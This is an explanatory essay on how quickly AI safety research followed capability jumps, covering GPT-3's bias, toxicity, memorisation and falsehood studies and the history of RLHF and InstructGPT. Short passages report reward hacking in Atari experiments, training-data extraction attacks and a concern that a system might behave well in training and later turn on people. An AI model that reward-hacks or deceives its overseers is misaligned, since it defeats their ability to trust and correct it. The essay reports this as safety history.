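# How quickly AI safety research has followed jumps in AI capability

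## What the lag is and how to date it

AI safety research is work that finds, measures, explains or reduces harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems. Much of it follows capability jumps, in which a company releases a system that reliably does something its predecessors could not. Researchers then look for ways the new ability can go wrong or be misused. Others publish ideas or tests years before any system exists to try them on. For each jump, we can ask how long it took until someone studied the risks and how long until someone did something about them, and these two lags may differ greatly.

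Almost all the systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Developers feed very large amounts of text through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm, rather than a person writing rules by hand, adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network predicts badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, divides this work into stages. The first, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add four more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Further training turns the base model into one that follows instructions.

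A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a frontier model of 2020 is no longer one in 2026. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer, that acts over many steps with little human direction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus AI, which searches the web, writes software and buys things online. A person can decide not to act on a chatbot's mistaken answer, but an agent may complete a mistaken purchase before anyone can stop it.

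The length of the delay matters most if safety work can only follow capabilities, which researchers dispute. The outcome would then depend on whether a countermeasure arrives before the first serious misuse or failure. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the survey, argued in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that capabilities still advance much faster than the means of managing their risks, and cited hackers' use of Claude Code, a programming agent, in late 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats part of the danger as a hazard that builds up with every month a model of a given capability is in the world, so each month of delay adds risk. Nobody knows how much, because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research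 provides. A slow response also doesn't prove that disaster is near. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the mismatch as τ_AI < τ_response, meaning that consequential new capabilities are deployed at shorter intervals than people need to assess them and respond adequately. It adds that older restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and that a company can hold back deployment until the controls are ready.

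### Four measures

Security researchers already measure a similar lag for software flaws. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) computes how long attackers had been using known flaws before a fix appeared. Each measure has exactly one start and one end, and the interval is negative if the fix came before the attack. If a date is missing, the measure is treated as unavailable rather than zero.

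The same rules apply to AI safety, with four measures devised to compare seven cases from 2020 to 2026. None of these measures is an established term in the field.

- **Discovery lag** is the time from the jump to the first public report of a given failure.
- **Study lag** is the time from the jump to the first systematic published study of that failure.
- **Mitigation lag** is the time from the jump to the first countermeasure in use on a deployed system.
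- **Lead** is the time by which an idea, method or test existed before the jump it turned out to serve.

The first three belong to a failure, and one jump can have many failures, each with its own dates.

Heron is an invented model that serves as an example here. Its developer releases it on 1 March 2021, and it is the first model to write whole working programs on request. Two weeks later a programmer complains on a forum that Heron's programs store users' passwords in files anyone can read. In December a university group publishes a study that counts how often this happens in two thousand requests. The developer adds a filter to Heron's output in June 2023. A paper from March 2016 had already described a test for unsafe code written by machines, but no machine could then write enough code to be tested. J is the date of the jump, R of the first report, S of the study, M of the countermeasure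 and T of the old test.

| Measure | From | To | Heron's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery lag (R − J) | 1 March 2021 | 15 March 2021 | 14 days |
| Study lag (S − J) | 1 March 2021 | 1 December 2021 | 9 months |
| Mitigation lag (M − J) | 1 March 2021 | 1 June 2023 | 27 months |
| Lead (J − T) | 1 March 2016 | 1 March 2021 | 5 years |

A journalist could accurately write that people caught Heron's flaw within two weeks, that the flaw lasted for more than two years, or that a researcher had foreseen it five years ahead. The lead did not help Heron's users by itself, because somebody still had to find the 2016 test and run it, and nobody in this story did so.

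An average would be a misleading summary of such numbers. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite earlier work on how soon after a flaw's disclosure someone publishes code to exploit it. The median was 2 days, but a few very slow cases pulled the mean up to 91. With seven cases, a single slow one would have the same effect.

### When the jump happened

Heron's release date was given, but for real models the starting date is a choice that can change the measured lag by months. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and its developers then spent months testing it and building safeguards. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023) gives the public release date as 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended. If Heron's developer had also finished training seven months before release, counting from that date would increase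 the discovery lag from 14 days to seven and a half months, even though the programmer on the forum was no slower.

Some models have no general release from which to measure the lag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, dates its first internal use to 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review for misaligned behaviour. The card itself is dated 7 April, six weeks later. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, and Anthropic decided to give access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Later that year Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards in Fable 5 that block tasks in fields such as cybersecurity. February, April and the later launch are all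 defensible dates for the arrival of this ability, and on a strict reading of "public release" the general public has yet to receive it.

Other models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model only in-house for the model's whole lifetime. Outsiders often cannot learn the internal dates either, because no standard procedure exists for reporting on such models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

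Public release is therefore the sensible default date, if only because anyone can check it. It is also fair to outside researchers, who cannot study a model until they can use it. However, it makes developers look faster than they are, because a company that has had a model for seven months can publish a safety study on release day and be recorded as having a study lag of zero. For some risks, public release is the wrong date, because a model that works on a company's own code and training systems can do damage there long before any customer sees it. In those cases the internal date belongs next to the public one, if it is known.

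### When the research arrived

The end of the interval is no easier to date than the start. Researchers usually post a preprint, a version that has not yet been peer reviewed, and a journal may publish the paper much later or never. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked the age of the newest model tested in each of 40 studies of AI systems. The median was 56 days in the 14 preprints and 395 days in the 25 journal articles. These were different papers, hand-picked for variety, so the eleven-month difference is not an estimate of the delay caused by peer review. It does show that dating one case by its preprint and another by its journal publication would badly distort a comparison.

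For AI safety, the lag has to end at the first public version of a work, because journal dates would leave many cases with no end date. In *AI safety*, a count of the field's publications up to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) remarked that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached a peer-reviewed outlet and appeared only as preprints, or on blogs and in the comments under them. Some organisations had decided not to publish most of their work. However, a recently posted paper may still rely on old evidence. Iacono found three preprints, posted on a single day in July 2026, whose newest models were 455 to 722 days old, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds that academic papers often test models that other models have already surpassed.

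Deciding which paper counts is harder. The first paper on a failure may contain only a striking example, and the first with a method that others take up may come years later. Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of the delay between health research and its benefits and found few that they could compare. Three sources gave a figure of 17 years, but each measured something different: the time from original research to practice, the span of several generations of papers on newborn care, and the time from a drug's discovery to its arrival on the market. One study in the review found that a paper introducing a new statistical technique needed four to six years to gather 25 citations, while an article explaining a technique could gather 500 in the same time. Dating a field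 by its first influential paper instead of its first paper will shift the date by years, though both choices are valid.

The word "systematic" in the definition of study lag is meant to exclude single examples. A study qualifies if it measures a failure over many trials or explains what causes it. Deciding whether a study qualifies still takes judgement, and when two papers have a reasonable claim to set the date, both dates matter.

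Each of these dates is also the latest possible date for the event. Somebody may have noticed Heron's password problem on day three and told only a colleague. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 1,041 of the 3,756 dates of first attack fall on days when a catalogue added a backlog of old entries. Those dates record when the entries were added, and the attacks had begun earlier, often by years.

### How the record misleads

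A failure that nobody studied has no study date, so any list of study lags omits it. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites research finding that only a quarter of promising discoveries in basic medical science had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. For discoveries that did lead to a highly cited human study, the median time to the first one was 24 years, but that figure leaves out the discoveries that never did. Findings of "no effect" can also be delayed. In one review that Morris and colleagues discuss, clinical trials with null or negative results took six to eight years to appear, against four to five for positive ones. A safety team that looks for a failure and does not find it has a similarly dull result to report. Any set of cases drawn from published research, including the seven here, therefore tends to over-represent abilities whose risks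 somebody examined.

Recent jumps pose a different problem because researchers have had less time to study them. By October 2026, a jump from mid-2020 could show a study lag of six years, but a jump from January 2026 cannot show one longer than nine months, because any slower study has yet to appear. Averaging only the completed lags therefore makes the field seem to be speeding up, while counting papers per jump makes the newest abilities look neglected. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy address this by leaving unfinished intervals open and marking them as ongoing.

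A measured lag can also grow over time without researchers slowing down. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest model a medical study names to the study's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026. Part of that rise was inevitable, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter, and a model from late 2022 was only a few months old in early 2023. They therefore calculated what the lag would have been if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of model families, and got 10.92 quarters. The actual lag was shorter because medical researchers had moved to newer models, though at only a little over half the rate needed to keep it steady.

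Growth in the literature also distorts raw counts. The same search found 52 papers in the first quarter of 2023 and 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026, a 45-fold increase. A topic within that literature whose output rose tenfold would still have lost more than three quarters of its share. Juric and colleagues saw a marked increase in safety research from 2015 on, and listed the growing number of outlets among the biases in their count. Using shares corrects for some of this. First dates are less affected than raw counts, but growth still affects them, because with many more people looking, someone is likely to find a given failure sooner even if no single researcher works any faster.

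## GPT-3 and the first measurements of its harms

GPT-3 is a base model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. Its predecessor GPT-2, which OpenAI first released in spring 2019, has 1.5 billion in its largest version. The two work in much the same way. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 570 gigabytes of text and GPT-2 on 40, and that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that scale alone had produced new abilities.

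GPT-3's main new ability was picking up a task from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Before GPT-3, getting a language model to translate or answer questions usually required retraining it on thousands of worked examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put between 10 and 100 examples into the model's input, added a new case and let GPT-3 continue the text, without changing any of its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples, a record for models that answer without looking anything up. It did badly on some other tests, including several reading comprehension tests.

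OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, the parameters needed to run the model. On 11 June 2020 it opened an interface through which approved customers could send text to the model and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off a customer who misused it but could not recall a published model. Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI promised to end access for harassment, spam or radicalisation. These rules guarded against misuse from the first day, but they restricted what customers could do without changing the model itself.

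Researchers also had to apply for access. By September 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and had admitted "a very limited number of researchers", giving priority to work on fairness and representation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists researchers at the Middlebury Institute among those who tried the interface before its launch.

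GPT-3 was not publicly released in the ordinary sense, and sources give different dates for its release. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* dates OpenAI's unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, although the paper had been out since May. The most defensible starting date is 11 June, the first day outsiders in general could ask to use the model.

### Bias and misuse in the release paper

Brown and colleagues had already tested GPT-3 for some of the harms themselves. To measure gender bias, they gave it openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of a male word coming next with that of a female word. The male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. They also averaged, across occupations, the logarithm of the female probability divided by the male one. The average was −1.11, and it fell to −2.14 when the opening described a "competent" worker. If the logarithms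 are natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female words, and more than eight times as likely when the worker was described as competent.

Brown and colleagues generated 800 short texts for each prompt about race or religion and counted the words that appeared. Texts about Black people had the least positive vocabulary in five of the seven model sizes, though the differences between races narrowed slightly in the larger models. "Terrorism" and "violent" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. They called all these results preliminary and warned that prompts that mention race will produce text about race that might not otherwise appear.

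"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, had less to measure on misuse. It reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and called this "a concerning milestone". The researchers also monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misusing GPT-2 after its release, but few experiments since then and no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts they consulted saw no change in the operations of well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. The researchers therefore judged that less skilled actors posed no immediate threat, but expected malicious interest to grow once models became more reliable. That forecast was based on the behaviour of people who had only GPT-2, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done with GPT-3.

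### Testing GPT-3, or GPT-2 in its place

In September 2020, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues published *RealToxicityPrompts*, the first large measurement from outside OpenAI. They had a place in OpenAI's academic programme and could test GPT-3. They also tested GPT-1, a small version of GPT-2 and two variants of another model, CTRL. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had the models complete the first halves, 25 times each. Perspective API, a commercial tool for moderating comments, scored the completions for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion.

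GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 tries for 50% of harmless openings and 87% of toxic ones. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, fewer than 3% of individual completions from them would be toxic. The scoring tool is imperfect, since detectors of this kind overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority.

GPT-2's figures were almost the same, at 48% and 88%, even though the version tested was over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the models' similar training text may explain this. Researchers could therefore have found the problem, at nearly the same severity, without GPT-3. The paper cites work from 2019 that had already found nonsense phrases that trigger toxic text in GPT-2.

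The experiments on reducing toxicity used only GPT-2. Further training on non-toxic text lowered the rate of toxic output for harmless openings from 48% to 23%, and a method that steers the model's internal activity while it writes lowered it to 17%. Banning a list of words lowered it only to 43%. The steering method needs the model's weights, so outsiders could not have run it on GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. Further training may have been possible, because OpenAI advertised that users could train on their own examples through the interface. The few researchers with access to GPT-3 could therefore measure its toxicity without delay, but they could not try the most effective remedy on it.

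In December 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. The researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 generate 200,000 texts in each of three ways, then looked for passages that the model predicted unusually easily. One of their six tests compared the model's confidence with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the same text, since a passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. They selected 1,800 candidates and checked them by web search, and OpenAI staff compared them with the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of the 1,800, including 16 that contained the contact details of private individuals.

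The researchers chose GPT-2 because an attack on it would do little harm, since both the model and the web pages behind it were already public. They seem to have had enough access to study GPT-3 as well. The attack needs only a model's outputs and word probabilities, the paper describes GPT-3's interface as a realistic target, and two of the twelve researchers worked at OpenAI. Using a model that anyone could download probably made a thorough study possible sooner, but the study did not measure how much private text was in GPT-3. The paper's only direct evidence about GPT-3 is one memorised passage among 1,000 sample texts that OpenAI had published.

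The rest is extrapolation, but it had some basis. In one experiment, the researchers looked for web addresses that were repeated within a single training document. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, a medium version reproduced about half of those, and the smallest reproduced none. The researchers expected leakage to get worse in models a hundred times larger. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later calculated that the 2020 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. The 2023 work also extracted text from ChatGPT, almost three years after the GPT-2 study. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes this as the first large-scale attack of its kind on a commercially deployed model trained to behave as its developer wanted.

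In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the best-known critique of the period, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing research on the risks of ever larger language models but did not test any model themselves. They urged developers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting, and to select and document their training text instead of taking in everything on the web. Emily Bender told UW News that it was the first exhaustive review of its kind. They presented the paper at a conference on 10 March 2021, nine months after the interface opened, but had submitted it in October 2020, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. More than half of the apparent delay was therefore the time between submission and presentation. The same article reports that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to take her name off the paper.

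### A failure that grew with size

Toxicity was about as common in a small GPT-2 as in GPT-3, so researchers could have studied it in either. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for a failure that should get worse as models improve. Language models learn to produce likely text, so if people often repeat a superstition online, a better model will reproduce it more faithfully. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered with a remark about not being able to see anything in it, while the largest answered with a prediction of seven years of bad luck.

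The test, published in September 2021, has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and conspiracies. Each is a question that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. Human judges marked an answer as true if it contained no false statements, so "No comment" counted as true. They marked separately whether it was informative. The largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully when its instructions encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a human participant. With standard instructions, the scores by model size were as follows:

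| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

On TruthfulQA, truthfulness drops by six points between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. A researcher with only those models could easily have dismissed the drop as a quirk of the questions. Across the GPT-3 models, it is almost 17 points. The failure was present before 2020, but its full extent could not appear until somebody had built a very large model. The test also depended on such a model, because researchers developed its questions by trying them out on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

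The main reason to doubt the trend is that Lin and colleagues threw out questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which was bound to lower that model's score in particular. They kept 437 questions after this filtering and wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380 questions, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.284 at 175 billion. The final drop in the table may therefore come from the filtering.

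The wider decline is harder to attribute to the filtering. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models not used in the filtering, fell from 43.6% true answers at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion, though not smoothly. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. However, the small models scored higher on the original questions partly because they often said nothing of substance. The share of answers both true and informative did not fall steadily with size, as the last column shows. The share of confident, relevant falsehoods did grow, and those are the answers most likely to mislead someone.

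Other developers soon started using both benchmarks. In December 2021, *GLaM* used RealToxicityPrompts to assess a new model, and by early 2022 outside groups had run TruthfulQA on four newer systems, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. With changes to training or access to a web browser, the largest of these models no longer did worse than smaller ones, though the best still scored far below humans. None of these scores are for current systems.

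### The lags

Counted from 11 June 2020, the delays were these. Where no earlier report is known, the discovery lag is an upper limit.

| Failure | Discovery lag | Study lag | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, racial and religious bias | None (reported in the May paper) | None, if a preliminary study counts | GPT-3 |
| Toxic text | At most 3 months | 3 months | GPT-3 and GPT-2 |
| Memorised training data | At most 6 months | 6 months | GPT-2 |
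| Falsehoods that increase with size | At most 15 months | 15 months | GPT-3, GPT-2 and others |

The lag for bias is zero partly because the developer could study the model before releasing it. The lags for toxicity and memorisation are measured from GPT-3, but GPT-2 already had both problems. Each study appeared about a year and a half after GPT-2's first release in the spring of 2019. Only the 15-month lag for TruthfulQA is clearly tied to GPT-3, because showing the extent of the problem required a model of that size.

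## GPT-3 and training with human feedback

The main method for reducing GPT-3's toxicity and falsehoods by changing the model itself was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI made models trained with human feedback the default for its customers in January 2022, more than a year and a half after it opened its interface to GPT-3. The method was several years old by then, and OpenAI had tried it on GPT-2 before announcing GPT-3.

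### The method before GPT-3

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he first wrote about it in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to get an AI system to do what people want was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it towards the highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well in training and later turn on people too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies, but most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 raised a more mundane objection, that human judgements were too expensive to train on.

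Christiano, Leike and colleagues answered that objection in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using Atari games and simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. A game's score can serve as the reward, but it is unclear how to write a formula for a good backflip. The researchers instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these preferences, and the program trained with those predictions as its reward. A simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

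On eight robot tasks, a program trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real reward. The Atari results were more uneven, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of the game Qbert. But the method was cheap by the researchers' estimates, at about $25 in computing for an Atari run and about $36 in labour for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage.

They also found that the method could fail when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what counts as playing well. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons.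 Their program beat one trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games, but they too reported cases of reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what people wanted.

Christiano next planned a version for language models, which he hoped to finish in the first half of 2018. He also wanted a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Amplification is a more ambitious method in which people use AI systems to help them with hard tasks. He later called both timelines "about 2.5x too optimistic". An early prototype from mid-2017 used an older kind of language model and did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of the software for training large language models while others at OpenAI were developing GPT-2. The team published its results in September 2019, 27 months after the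 Atari paper. Part of the delay therefore came from waiting for better language models and the tools to train them.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes that project, which used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In some tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and paid labellers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

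Summarising went less well. After training on 60,000 choices by labellers, the models mostly copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, perhaps because copying made accuracy quick to check. The models had learned to produce summaries that the labellers preferred, but the labellers' judgements differed from the researchers'. On one set of summaries, labellers picked the same option as the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

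Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their labellers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). The models had the same design as GPT-3 but only 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts to those by the posts' own writers 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap between training with human feedback and training by imitation alone.

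Christiano thought this version seemed ready for use in products. It appeared in September 2020, three months after GPT-3's interface opened. RLHF preceded GPT-3 by about five years if we count from his first post, three years from the Atari paper and nine months from the first published test on GPT-2. The lead is longer if we include work from 2011 and 2012, cited by Christiano and colleagues, on learning from human preferences in much simpler systems. OpenAI already knew about RLHF, since Tom Brown, who is listed first on the GPT-3 paper, had worked on both the Atari paper and the GPT-2 project.

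### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. First, labellers demonstrated good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out that imitation does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym.

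The researchers therefore also taught a reward model which answers people prefer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, altered to output a single number instead of text. Its training aimed to give the better answer in each pair the higher score, by reducing a quantity called the loss. For one pair, the loss is

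loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where x is the prompt, a is the answer the labeller preferred, b is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person would prefer a. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

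Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, Kahn (2022) reports in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* quotes InstructGPT as replying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

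Suppose the reward model scores the explanation 1.5 and the list of requests 0.5, and a labeller prefers the explanation. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the list, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so the mistaken prediction has a stronger effect (0.73) than the correct one (0.27). If the labeller prefers the explanation and it already scores 3 points more than the list, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair hardly affects training.

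This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The full loss averages over all the pairs in each ranking and over all prompts. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new ones badly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

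In the final step, reinforcement learning, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. If nothing holds it back, a model can drift towards strange text that scores well only because the reward model has never seen anything like it. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the one trained on demonstrations:

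reward = r(x, y) − β log(p_new(y|x) / p_start(y|x))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give the explanation of the moon landing, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the model from settling on a single kind of answer.

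### What InstructGPT changed

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the demonstrations, rank the answers and judge the finished models. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 received examples to help it follow instructions.

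The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3, because the test prompts came from customers using an early version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did, although both groups came from the same two companies.

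The effect on specific harms was more mixed. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often", and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated the gains.

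When asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Asking it to be respectful made it look more biased on those tests, perhaps because it had become more certain of its answers in general.

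These results make sense if RLHF mainly taught the model to follow instructions. During training, the labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the training may make misuse easier, and calls reliable refusal an open research problem.

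InstructGPT also picked up habits that the labellers had rewarded. OpenAI told them to value humility about what one knows, which is probably why the model often hedged when a question had a clear answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer listed several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them labelled each comparison. InstructGPT's behaviour therefore reflects the preferences of a small group following OpenAI's instructions.

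### Dating the countermeasure

OpenAI put an early version of InstructGPT on its interface in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default on 27 January 2022. The mitigation lags are about 7 and 19½ months from the interface's opening on 11 June 2020, or about 8 and 20 months from the GPT-3 paper in May 2020.

The earlier date makes RLHF seem to have arrived sooner than it did, because OpenAI had trained those first models on demonstrations alone, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the January 2022 models on the same human data as the models in the paper, but with a "similar but slightly different" method that it promised to describe later. Commenters under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's index of models, add that a later model, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating the outputs that people rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003,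 was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model and released a few days before ChatGPT in November 2022. If only the complete method counts, the lag could be as long as 29 months, although one commenter argues that imitating the highest-rated outputs is itself a form of reinforcement learning.

Counting changes to the model itself and leaving aside OpenAI's separate filters for unsafe text, the record for each failure by 27 January 2022 was as follows:

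| Failure | Effect of the new training | Mitigation lag |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time at equal size | About 7 months (early version) or 19½ months (default) |
| Inventing facts | Down from 41% to 21% on tasks with a supplied text | At most 19½ months |
| Toxic text | About 25% less, only when the prompt asks for respect | At most 19½ months, for a partial remedy |
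| Social bias | No significant improvement | Still open |

Computing power was not the main reason OpenAI took so long to apply to GPT-3 a method it had working in September 2019. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second). The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT needed 4.9 for training on demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning, less than 2% of the original amount in total.

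The researchers lacked suitable prompts because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Labellers had to write the first ones, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for access. Customers began to send real instructions once the early InstructGPT was on the Playground, a page for trying out models. OpenAI told them that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

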